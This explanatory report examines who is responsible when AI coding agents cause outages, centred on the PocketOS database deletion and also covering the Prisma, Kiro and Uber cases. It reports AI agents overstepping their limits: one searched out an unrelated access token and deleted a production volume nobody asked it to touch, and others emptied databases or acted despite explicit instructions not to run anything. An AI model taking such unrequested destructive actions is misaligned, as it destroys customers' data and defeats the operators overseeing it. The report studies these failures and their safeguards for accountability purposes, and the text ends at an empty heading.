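# Who is responsible when an AI coding agent causes an outage

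## What is a coding agent, and which parties stand behind its actions?

An AI coding agent is software that writes code, runs commands, calls other programs and changes computer systems, with little or no human approval at each step. Examples include Claude Code, Cursor, Replit's agent and Amazon's Kiro. Earlier coding assistants suggested lines of code for a programmer to accept or reject, whereas an agent carries out its own suggestions. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) identifies this shift from suggestion to execution as the main source of the accidents it covers.

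*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites an estimate that about 29% of the projects on GitHub, a large code-hosting site, had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Some agents have deleted databases and taken services offline. When that happens, at least four parties have usually had a part in it, and each can blame the others: the company that trained the AI model, the company that packaged it as a coding product, the company whose servers carried out the command, and the firm that deployed the agent.

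### From a request to a change in a live system

A coding agent works in a loop. In each cycle, according to *TrajMark* (2026), the agent observes the state of a project, gets the next decision from a language model, executes a tool, and records the action and the result. The language model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the scaffolding, reads commands in that text and runs them on a real machine.

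An agent's command needs an access token to change anything on another company's servers. The token is a stored credential, typically a long string of characters, that lets whoever holds it act on a system within the limits set on it. The servers check that the token is valid, but they usually can't check whether the person behind the agent wanted that particular request.

Engineers usually keep more than one copy of a service. Production is the live copy, with real customers and data. Staging is a test copy, where a mistake does little harm. A command that is routine in staging can be disastrous in production, and its text may be nearly identical in both.

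An accident in July 2026 shows the whole chain. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about rebuilding part of a personal website. The developer connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 model directly to the site's production database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. The model issued a command for Prisma, a database management program. The command takes the address of a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties before rebuilding its structure from saved files. The model entered the production database's address instead, and Prisma emptied all 22 tables, including users and reviews. The developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources.

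The software around the model worked normally. The scaffolding ran the command it received, Prisma emptied the database at the address it received, and Supabase's servers carried out properly authenticated requests. The model got one part of one command wrong. That error did so much damage because the agent had full production access, with no read-only limit and no approval step before dangerous commands. Antipov attributes the accident to both that setup and the model.

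*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, counts an operation as destructive if it deletes, empties or overwrites something that already exists, so that data, its history or the means of restoring it may be lost. Al Hasan and Biswas use a narrower definition, which requires the command to be irreversible and unauthorised. The broader definition is more useful for questions of responsibility because authorisation is often disputed. The developer in July had authorised repairs to the database's structure, but it is debatable whether that covered a command that erased data as a side effect.

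An outage is a period when a service is unavailable to its users or too broken to use. Destructive actions and outages overlap only partly. According to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, a developer wrote in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer later removed the post, which, as far as the reporting shows, did not mention a public service going down. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are folders that point to other folders, so a deletion that follows one can wipe files elsewhere on the disk. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, an agent caused an outage without deleting anything. A developer had told it to add code and leave existing code alone. It added a component that could not run on the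 firm's servers, and the production system crashed.

### What each party controls

| Party | Examples | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Anthropic, OpenAI | The model's training, and so how reliably it follows a restriction or stops when something is unclear |
| Tool vendor | Cursor, Replit | The standing instructions to the model, the permissions, and which commands wait for human approval |
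| Infrastructure provider | Railway, AWS | How narrow a token can be, whether a deletion takes effect at once, where the provider's backups sit |
| Deploying firm | Any business using an agent on its own systems | Whether to use an agent, which tokens it can reach, what separate backups exist |

The operator is the person at the deploying firm, usually an engineer, who starts, configures or supervises the agent. Operators often work with access tokens, backups and deadlines that other people chose. The downstream customer is a person or business outside the firm that relies on its service. Downstream customers have no say in how the firm uses the agent, but they can lose a day's trade in an outage.

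One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic trains the Claude models and also sells Claude Code, so it can be both model developer and tool vendor. Amazon was tool vendor, infrastructure provider and deploying firm when its Kiro agent wiped a production environment in 2025, causing an outage that The Stack reports lasted 13 hours. In the July accident, one person with a hobby project filled the roles of both operator and deploying firm.

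Outsiders find it hardest to separate the model's part in a failure from the tool's. Al Hasan and Biswas examined 15 failures and traced nine to the model and six to the scaffolding. They call the result preliminary because public reports rarely include a full record of what the agent did. The sample probably also overrepresents model failures. The researchers had already excluded six of their 19 candidate systems because complaints about the tool, or about how people used it, dominated the public issue lists. The split is therefore poor evidence for dividing responsibility between model developers and tool vendors in general.

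### Four questions inside "who is to blame?"

In October 2026 an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television competition a few weeks before broadcast. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server, though nobody has shown that it was a coding agent. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor", not AI. The programme director blamed a failed backup system. These accounts could all be true, because "who is to blame?" combines at least four questions.

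One question is what caused the outage. This is a factual question, and it nearly always has many answers, because a but-for cause is any act or omission without which the harm would not have happened. The agent's command, the token and the missing backup all qualify, as do remote causes such as the decision to found the company.

Moral criticism is fair when someone knew or should have known of a danger, could reasonably have acted differently, and didn't. Many people who help cause an outage don't meet all of these conditions.

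Somebody must also explain the outage and repair the damage. This work can fall to people who did nothing wrong, such as a new head of engineering who inherited a predecessor's backups. Contracts, insurance and liability law determine who pays, and they can leave the loss with a party that nobody criticises.

After the July deletion, Claude wrote that the database was gone and that it was at fault. The message helps somewhat in establishing the cause, but it doesn't settle whether anyone deserves criticism, and software can't compensate the site's users.

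An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. A firm sells appointment software to dentists. One of its engineers asks an agent to delete old databases from staging and gives it a token that, according to the hosting company's documentation, works only in staging. A month earlier, the hosting company changed its system so that every token works everywhere. A manager there knew that customers relied on the old limit but held back the announcement until after a sales event. The agent finds a database with an ambiguous name and deletes it, and 200 dental practices lose their calendars for a day.

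The causes include the agent's command, the ambiguous name and the hosting company's change. The manager deserves most of the criticism, because the engineer had read the documentation and had no reason to doubt it. The dentists will ring the software firm, since they have never heard of the hosting company. The firm also has the backups, so it has to explain the outage and repair the damage. If the hosting contract caps compensation at one month's fees, the software firm or its insurer will bear most of the loss. If the engineer had noticed the week before that staging tokens opened production, and had carried on regardless, the engineer would deserve a good share of the criticism, but the dentists would still ring the software firm.

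### How common are these outages?

Nobody knows how often AI coding agents cause outages. The most quoted figures come from surveys by companies with a commercial interest in the results. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports one by Undo, which makes debugging tools. Undo questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026, and 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. Qodo, which sells code review, surveyed 500 American respondents in March 2026 for *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*. It also reports that 25% of organisations had suffered a complete outage because of AI-generated code.

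The surveys' commercial interest matters less than what they measured. Both cover AI-written code in general, including code that a person approved and that failed later. Such cases may well be most of the total, and neither survey separates out those in which an agent itself changed a live system. Kiteworks' *AI Agents* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey that does concern agents, in which 65% of organisations reported an incident, but Kiteworks, another vendor, discusses the figure largely in terms of exposed data.

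A big company is also more likely to have "at least one incident" because it ships more changes. Suppose a firm ships 100 AI-assisted changes in six months, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing an incident. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Volume may partly explain why organisations with more than 10,000 employees reported complete outages most often in Qodo's survey, at 40%, though Qodo stresses that fewer of them have automated checks on AI-written code.

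The label "AI-linked" can be even broader. In November 2026, several large American banks and the National Security Agency had outages. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a US senator's office linked them to botched software patches. AI models had found security flaws faster than staff could safely fix them, and people were rushing out the repairs. AI was part of the cause on this account, but the reporting describes no agent acting alone on a bank's systems.

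In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, written for the security vendor Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) found 188 cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which an AI system harmed an organisation with no attacker involved. They gathered 7,246 public reports from incident databases, the press and online forums, used a Claude model to sort them, and then reviewed the results by hand. Their total is hard to reconstruct because the three categories they describe add up to 218, which matches neither the 188 nor the 344 verified cases they give with attackers included. The categories also include trading losses and robotaxis that stranded their passengers. Deletions account for 65 cases and service or physical disruption for 30, so perhaps fewer than 100 resemble an outage caused by a coding agent.

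Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *The Agent Incident Registry* about what such a list can support, though their employer also sells agent security. Of their 487 records, 92 are failures with no attacker, and 87 of those did real harm. Only 38 of the 92 involve a generative AI system that itself took the action, and 34 of those did harm. They state that none of their counts can show how common incidents are. The registry samples what people publish. It has no record of how many agents ran without trouble, and people seldom report it when a safeguard works.

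Al Hasan and Biswas started from 16,586 complaints and reports about AI coding tools on GitHub and confirmed 547 safety failures, 134 of them destructive. Destructive failures therefore happen in everyday use, with nobody attacking the system. These counts also can't be turned into a rate per task, as the researchers acknowledge, and users are more likely to report a wiped disk than a small annoyance.

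Laboratory tests do have a known number of attempts. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks and made unrequested changes to their environment in up to 53% of runs on system tasks. Most of the examples are minor, like installing an extra package, and no customer depended on the test machines. How often such changes take down a production service depends heavily on which access tokens the agent has and what safeguards are in place, both of which differ between firms.

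## What happened at PocketOS, and what could each party have prevented?

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs the reservations, payments and customer records of car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, and Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. The model developer, tool vendor, infrastructure provider and deploying firm were four separate companies, whereas in Amazon's Kiro outage one company filled three of those roles. Two of the four companies involved in the PocketOS incident have published detailed accounts.

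PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted his account on X the next day. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the post had drawn more than 6.8 million views by 30 April. Railway responded with a blog post the following Tuesday, confirming the command, the token and the deletion. Only Crane describes what the agent was doing beforehand, and his post includes only fragments of the agent's session.

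### The deletion

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning one program's login details didn't match what another expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, which follows Crane's post closely, the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.

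The agent needed an access token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses customers use to reach a service) with Railway's command-line program. The token also gave access to everything else in the Railway account.

The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, which other programs use to give Railway instructions. Abdelwahab prints the request in Railway's reply to Crane, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It consists of the token, the operation's name (volumeDelete) and a long ID for the volume. Railway's servers accepted the token and deleted the volume. Crane put the time at nine seconds, which would have left a person watching almost no chance to step in.

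The request didn't name an environment, which probably explains how a job in staging destroyed production data. Railway's documentation page *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is that volume in one environment. The deletion command takes the ID of the whole volume. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared an ID. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but this part fits the documentation.

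PocketOS lost its backups along with the volume. Railway's backup feature takes snapshots of a volume, and Crane quoted a warning from Railway's *Backups* documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of them. The documentation still lists this among the feature's limitations. The newest copy that PocketOS could recover by itself was three months old.

### Two days without current data

Crane says in his X post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, that he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". PocketOS then went back online using the three-month-old copy.

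On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest customers no longer had an account in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane did not say in the post how many businesses were affected or estimate their losses.

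Press reports, among them Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, describe an outage of more than 30 hours. The figure comes from Crane, who was counting from the deletion to the moment of writing, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS was already running again with large gaps. The service was therefore completely down for less than 30 hours, but the recent data stayed missing for about two days, until Sunday evening. (Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows it with Monday's date, as a European reader would see a post from a Sunday evening in America.)

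The recovery seems to have been quick. Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and Crane agreed, saying that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out". That statement is hard to reconcile with Friday's exchange on X. Crane's post doesn't resolve the conflict, because he quotes Cooper's reply in it but later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. If the restoration took half an hour, most of the two days was spent getting the problem to someone who could solve it. Railway's engineers may also have done preparatory work over the weekend that neither man mentioned.

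### What the four companies said

Crane blamed Cursor first. He pointed out that Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop an agent's commands from altering or destroying production systems, and a Plan Mode in which an agent can only read until a person approves its plan. He also listed earlier failures, including a "critical bug" in Plan Mode that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025, after an agent deleted files and shut down running programs for a user who had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". PocketOS was paying for Anthropic's flagship model and had written safety rules into its project settings. Crane concluded that written instructions to a model are only advisory, and that the systems the agent connects to have to enforce the limits.

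Crane doesn't say whether Plan Mode was on or which commands PocketOS had allowed the agent to run without approval, so readers can't tell from the post whether Cursor's safeguards failed or were never in use. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule doesn't literally cover a request to a hosting company to delete a disk, although any engineer would see that the same caution applies.

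Crane thought Railway's failures were arguably worse than Cursor's, because they affected everyone who kept production data there. One request could destroy a volume without confirmation, the backups were in the same volume, and the tokens were far too powerful. He also objected to Railway promoting its MCP server on 23 April, the day before the deletion. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting AI tools to other software. The agent didn't use that server, so his complaint is about Railway's general caution about agents and has little to do with how the deletion happened.

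Crane said less about PocketOS's own role. He admitted that the company had kept the token in a file the agent could reach, and wrote that it "would never have stored it" had it known what the token could do. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News a few days later. In his post, he advised other customers to make sure that Railway's backups aren't their only copy. He didn't explain why PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere.

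Railway said its system had worked as designed. Abdelwahab wrote that the request carried a valid token and that the API "honored it", as it would have for a person or an automated script. Customers' scripts rely on that behaviour. He also conceded that deletions through the API took effect at once, whereas those made on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, and that the process for creating a token had steered PocketOS towards more access than it needed.

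In a statement to ABC News, Cooper put more weight on the customer, saying that a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything had called a "legacy endpoint", an old entry point to the API that lacked the delay. The word "legacy" is doubtful because, ten days before the incident, Railway's public guide to managing volumes listed the same deletion command alongside the ordinary ones, with a warning that deletion was permanent but no sign that the command was out of date.

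Railway had been more forgiving about human mistakes. In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, which introduced the 48-hour undo for volumes before the incident, Abdelwahab wrote that accidentally deleting production isn't "a skill issue" and blamed the tools. In the article's simplified code, a volume is deleted immediately if a setting called delayDeletion is off.

Cursor and Anthropic appear to have said nothing. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either by 30 April, and ABC News asked both for comment but printed no reply. Leib's article for ABC mistakenly calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor" and credits it with the guardrails that Railway announced. These reports mention no changes announced by Cursor. Crane promised a separate article about the model's part in the failure.

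### Could PocketOS have used a weaker token?

The sharpest factual conflict is about tokens. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so that every token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that Railway had four levels of access:

- Account tokens reach everything the user can reach. PocketOS's token was one of these.
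- Workspace tokens reach one team's projects.
- Project tokens reach one project, and can be tied to a single environment in it.
- OAuth gives an outside application whatever permissions the user agrees to on a consent screen.

Crane was wrong about environments and resources. Narrower tokens existed before the incident, and *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a support thread from about January 2026, discusses them. jjao, who started the thread, hadn't known that workspace tokens and account tokens were different, which supports Railway's admission that customers found the choice unclear. The thread also shows how people ended up with the broadest token, since jjao was advised to switch to an account token after a narrower one failed.

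Crane was largely right that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations. Railway had no read-only token and, as far as its published list of levels shows, no token that could only change domains. When mariocodesforfun asked on the forum in 2025 about read-only access, the reply was that a token should inherit its creator's permissions, so a customer could invite a user with a limited role and create the token from that account. This was a workaround, but it counts against Crane's claim that the API had no role-based control at all. Another customer in the thread asked for read-only tokens in about January 2026, for "a little more peace of mind" when using AI agents.

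Abdelwahab says "the right scope existed", and a project token tied to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But PocketOS needed the token to manage custom domains, which presumably belonged to the production service. If so, even the narrowest token that worked would have been a production token, and Abdelwahab doesn't say whether such a token could also have deleted the volume. Railway's narrower tokens would have been certain to protect PocketOS only if the company had kept every production token away from the agent.

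### Were the backups really gone?

Crane wrote that the agent's request destroyed every backup in the volume. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion spread through Railway's records and made the backups "look unavailable" on the dashboard. He wrote that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups", whether or not the customer has set up backups of its own.

Customers had heard something different before April. Around December 2025, a customer called umvision asked for help with missing data in the thread *Data Loss* and learned that Railway kept no copies beyond those made with its backup feature. umvision had that feature switched on, so it probably lost little. In *Production FUP*, another thread from before the incident, Railway's automated support assistant told a customer that the company did not retain "automatic infrastructure-level volume snapshots". These replies may have been mistaken,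 or Railway may have kept disaster backups for failures of its own equipment without considering them a service for customers who deleted something. Its public statements don't make clear which explanation is right.

The discrepancy may have prolonged the outage. On the Friday, Railway's documentation and its earlier support replies both indicated that the data could not be recovered. If Railway's support staff believed the same, that would help explain why PocketOS waited until Sunday for a recovery that took half an hour.

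### A customer's deletion on 13 April

Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer lost a production database through the same API command. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) reports that two volumes conflicted over the same location in the file system and the database wouldn't start. antjanlaban tried to fix the conflict by deleting one volume, but deleted the wrong one. The post is in the first person and doesn't mention an AI agent.

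A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, after which Railway also emails the customer a link for restoring the volume. The employee said the API "bypasses this safeguard".

The reply almost certainly came before 24 April. The forum shows only approximate ages, but a copy of the thread saved on 31 May lists the reply as "2 months ago". That fits mid-April, about six and a half weeks earlier, while a reply from 24 April or later would have been at most 37 days old. The employee also said the API still deleted immediately, and Railway changed that behaviour within days of the PocketOS incident.

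At least one person at Railway therefore knew that the API lacked the dashboard's protection and that a customer had just lost production data because of it. The engineers who could have added that protection presumably knew how the API worked, but the thread doesn't show whether they knew about the loss. The thread also shows that the API was dangerous even without AI, since a tired engineer with the wrong ID could do the same damage as an agent, though less often. The employee's reply doesn't mention disaster backups, so it is unclear whether Railway could have saved antjanlaban's data too.

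An earlier report did involve AI. In about March 2026, johanstivenrengifo wrote in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that an "integrated AI agent", asked to analyse a connection error, had deleted a production database along with its disk and set up an empty one. The agent may have been Railway's built-in assistant, but the post is too short to be sure. The thread has no reply from Railway.

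### Which safeguards would have worked?

Railway acted quickly, announcing in *Changelog #0288* (2026) on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API would now stay recoverable for 48 hours, as on the dashboard. It also delayed the deletion of the backups. The 48-hour rule was still in force in August, when a customer complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that a volume would not disappear, and Railway's support assistant explained the wait.

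Even with a delay of this kind, the production database would probably have lost its disk on the Friday afternoon, and somebody would have had to notice and undo the deletion. But recovery could have taken minutes, and the rental businesses would have had their bookings on Saturday morning.

Crane had asked for something stronger: a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent to a person by text message or email. That could have prevented the deletion altogether. It would also have broken automated scripts that delete volumes for good reasons, and Railway had promised customers that an authenticated command simply runs. The delay barely affects those scripts, which may be why Railway chose it. Even with a confirmation, an operator in a hurry might have approved the deletion as staging clean-up, because the ID in the agent's request was a string of random characters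 that didn't show it belonged to production. To be useful, the prompt would have had to name the service that was using the volume, as Crane suggested.

The delay also covers only one way of losing data. In May 2026 a business hosted on Railway lost its bookings and financial records to DROP SCHEMA CASCADE, a database command that removes a whole group of tables and everything that depends on them. The customer, docrocket-mad, cited the PocketOS recovery in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* and asked for the same treatment. docrocket-mad was told that Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume. The volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command, so without the customer's own backups there was nothing to restore. docrocket-mad accepted this but objected that the blog post had "arguably created the impression" of broader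 protection. An undo for deleted volumes would not have helped in the July accident with Prisma either, because the program emptied the tables but left the database in place.

Railway made less progress on tokens. Abdelwahab promised to review how customers create them, and by August Railway was telling users to choose the narrowest token that would work. That month dimau, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, asked for a read-only token so that an agent couldn't delete production data. Railway still didn't have one, and the answer pointed to the MCP server instead. Abdelwahab says this server uses short-lived tokens, lets customers choose which projects a tool may reach and offers only a fixed set of operations, so that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the PocketOS agent never used the MCP server, and an agent that finds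 an old account token on a developer's disk can still call the API directly.

PocketOS could have kept that token off any machine where the agent ran. This would have stopped the deletion whatever Railway's tokens allowed, and PocketOS could have done it without understanding those tokens, by treating any production credential as dangerous. It could also have kept a nightly copy of the database with another company. The agent would still have taken the service down, but PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings, rather than three months' worth, while it waited for Railway. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide available by August, explains how to make such copies and advises customers to practise restoring one, because a backup that nobody has restored is "unverified".

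Less is known about what Cursor and Anthropic could have done. An approval prompt in Cursor would have shown a person the request before it was sent, but it is unclear from Crane's account whether PocketOS had turned such prompts off. Anthropic could in principle have trained the model to stop and ask when it hit an obstacle like the credential mismatch. The rental businesses had no safeguard of their own against the deletion, though their emails and payment records helped them rebuild some bookings.

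In the table below, "stops" means the safeguard would have prevented the deletion of the production volume on 24 April, and "shortens" means it would only have reduced the length of the outage by getting the data back sooner.

| Safeguard | Who controlled it | Likely effect on 24 April | What changed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model that stops and asks before deleting anything | Anthropic | Stops | No change announced by 30 April |
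| Human approval before the agent sends the request | Cursor built the prompts; PocketOS chose its settings | Stops, if the operator had recognised the danger | No change announced by 30 April |
| Production tokens kept out of the agent's reach | PocketOS | Stops | None reported |
| A token tied to staging | Railway offered it; PocketOS chose the token | Stops, but such a token might not have been able to manage the domains | Railway promised a clearer process and now advises the narrowest token |
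| A token that can change domains and nothing else | Railway | Stops | Not reported; still no read-only tokens in about August 2026 |
| Confirmation by a person outside the agent's control | Railway | Stops, if the message had made clear that the volume was in production | Railway chose a delay instead |
| A 48-hour undo for deletions through the API | Railway | Shortens, perhaps to minutes | Added within days and still in force in August 2026 |
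| Backups that outlast the volume | Railway | Shortens | Railway now delays their deletion too; the documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes them |
| A recent copy with another company | PocketOS | Shortens | None reported |
| Quick access to staff who can restore disaster backups | Railway | Shortens, from about two days to perhaps an hour | No guaranteed recovery time reported |

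## Why does blame settle on the person nearest the agent?

PocketOS's founder told his side first and put most of the blame on his suppliers. An engineer inside a large company can rarely do that. When automated machinery fails, press coverage and sometimes the courts focus on the last person at the controls, even if that person had little influence over what went wrong. Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

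### How the operator ends up with the blame

In the process Elish describes, automation first takes over most of the work while formal responsibility stays with a person. Under a decades-old American regulation, the pilot in command of an aircraft is "directly responsible" for its operation, although the autopilot may control most of a flight. The pilot mostly monitors, which dulls attention and lets skills fade. When the software can't handle a situation, it returns control at short notice, often in an emergency. If the pilot fails to cope, the software has still worked as designed, and the pilot looks like the only part of the system that failed.

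Safety certification reinforces this. American standards treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Regulators certify the software by itself, and according to Elish no certificate covers how well the pilot and the software work together. A failed handover can therefore only be classed as pilot error.

Her clearest example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without those readings the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbuses. The aircraft also dropped the protections that normally override a pilot's dangerous moves. One pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. Recovering from a stall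 requires pushing the nose down. For a time the two pilots moved their control sticks in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing.

The stall warning then became misleading. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected its readings as invalid, and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

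French investigators listed the cockpit's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, along with the crew's responses. Their inquiry therefore recognized failures in how people and machines worked together, but American news outlets mostly left these out of their headlines and led with the pilots. Elish points out that CNN waited until the second half of its story to explain that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

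Elish relies on a handful of famous accidents, so her paper can't show how common the pattern is. Controlled experiments on blame are a better test of what people generally do. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case the blame went to the manufacturer. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry, the technicians couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned, and the software had plainly failed to do what its designers intended.

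Outages caused by coding agents usually lack these features. News of a deletion can spread within a day, before anyone has investigated. The agent's command is usually valid, so every component can appear to have worked properly, as Railway said of its own system after the PocketOS deletion. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that many accidents happen while every part is doing what its specification requires. It also criticises common approaches to AI safety for shifting responsibility onto front-line developers and users. An approval prompt can have that effect. An engineer who has approved 300 harmless commands will probably not read the next one closely, but the log will still show that a human approved it.

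### What happened to the safety driver in Tempe?

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to take over if the software failed. Elish notes that within days the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

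Twenty months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report found that the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, switching instead between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It then delayed emergency braking for a second, as designed, in case of a false alarm.

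Several of Uber's decisions had left Vasquez as nearly the only safeguard:

- Uber switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two radar systems might interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash Uber changed its radar frequency and left the Volvo braking on.
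- About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second employee in each car.
- Cameras in the cars filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.
- Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager.

Vasquez had also done something seriously wrong. She streamed a television show on her phone for the entire trip, against company rules, and spent about a third of the trip looking down towards it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin reacting in time to prevent the crash. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

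The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. That order is slightly misleading, because eleven of the investigation's 19 findings concern Uber's software or management and two concern Vasquez's inattention, which the NTSB called "a typical effect of automation complacency". The better an automated system performs, the less closely people watch it, and Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and American law bars using its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

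Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Meyer (2019), and in March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The law firm Jones Day (2019) says the prosecutor's office didn't explain its reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reports that her lawyer told the court Uber should share the blame, because putting her in the car without a colleague meant it was only a matter of time before something happened. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

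The prosecutor was right about the job, but people are known to do that job badly. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the case, asks whether anyone could reasonably have responded instantly. According to the NTSB's figures, she didn't need to. It is harder to say whether Uber could reasonably expect a person to stay alert alone, night after night, in a car that almost never needed help. Elish mentions that Google changed the focus of its self-driving programme after deciding that it couldn't solve this handover problem, so at least one other company had treated the danger as a reason to change the design.

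### Amazon's Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, these sources said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that the agent determined it needed to "delete and recreate the environment".

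Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said someone had misconfigured a role, a set of permissions that a person or program can use. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. No customer had contacted Amazon about it. Amazon called the interruption "brief" but did not say how long it lasted.

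The two sides also disagreed about whether this was the only such incident. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who told the Financial Times of "at least two production outages" in which engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention". The employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the other outage involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but GeekWire notes that the Financial Times had reported that Amazon acknowledged a second incident.

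These statements may be less contradictory than they sound. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* says the earlier incident didn't touch any "customer-facing AWS service". If so, Amazon could truthfully deny that the incident had affected AWS's customers, even if the employee was also right to count it as a production outage. Nobody outside Amazon can check, because AWS's internal report on the December outage has never become public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

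### Could any tool have done it?

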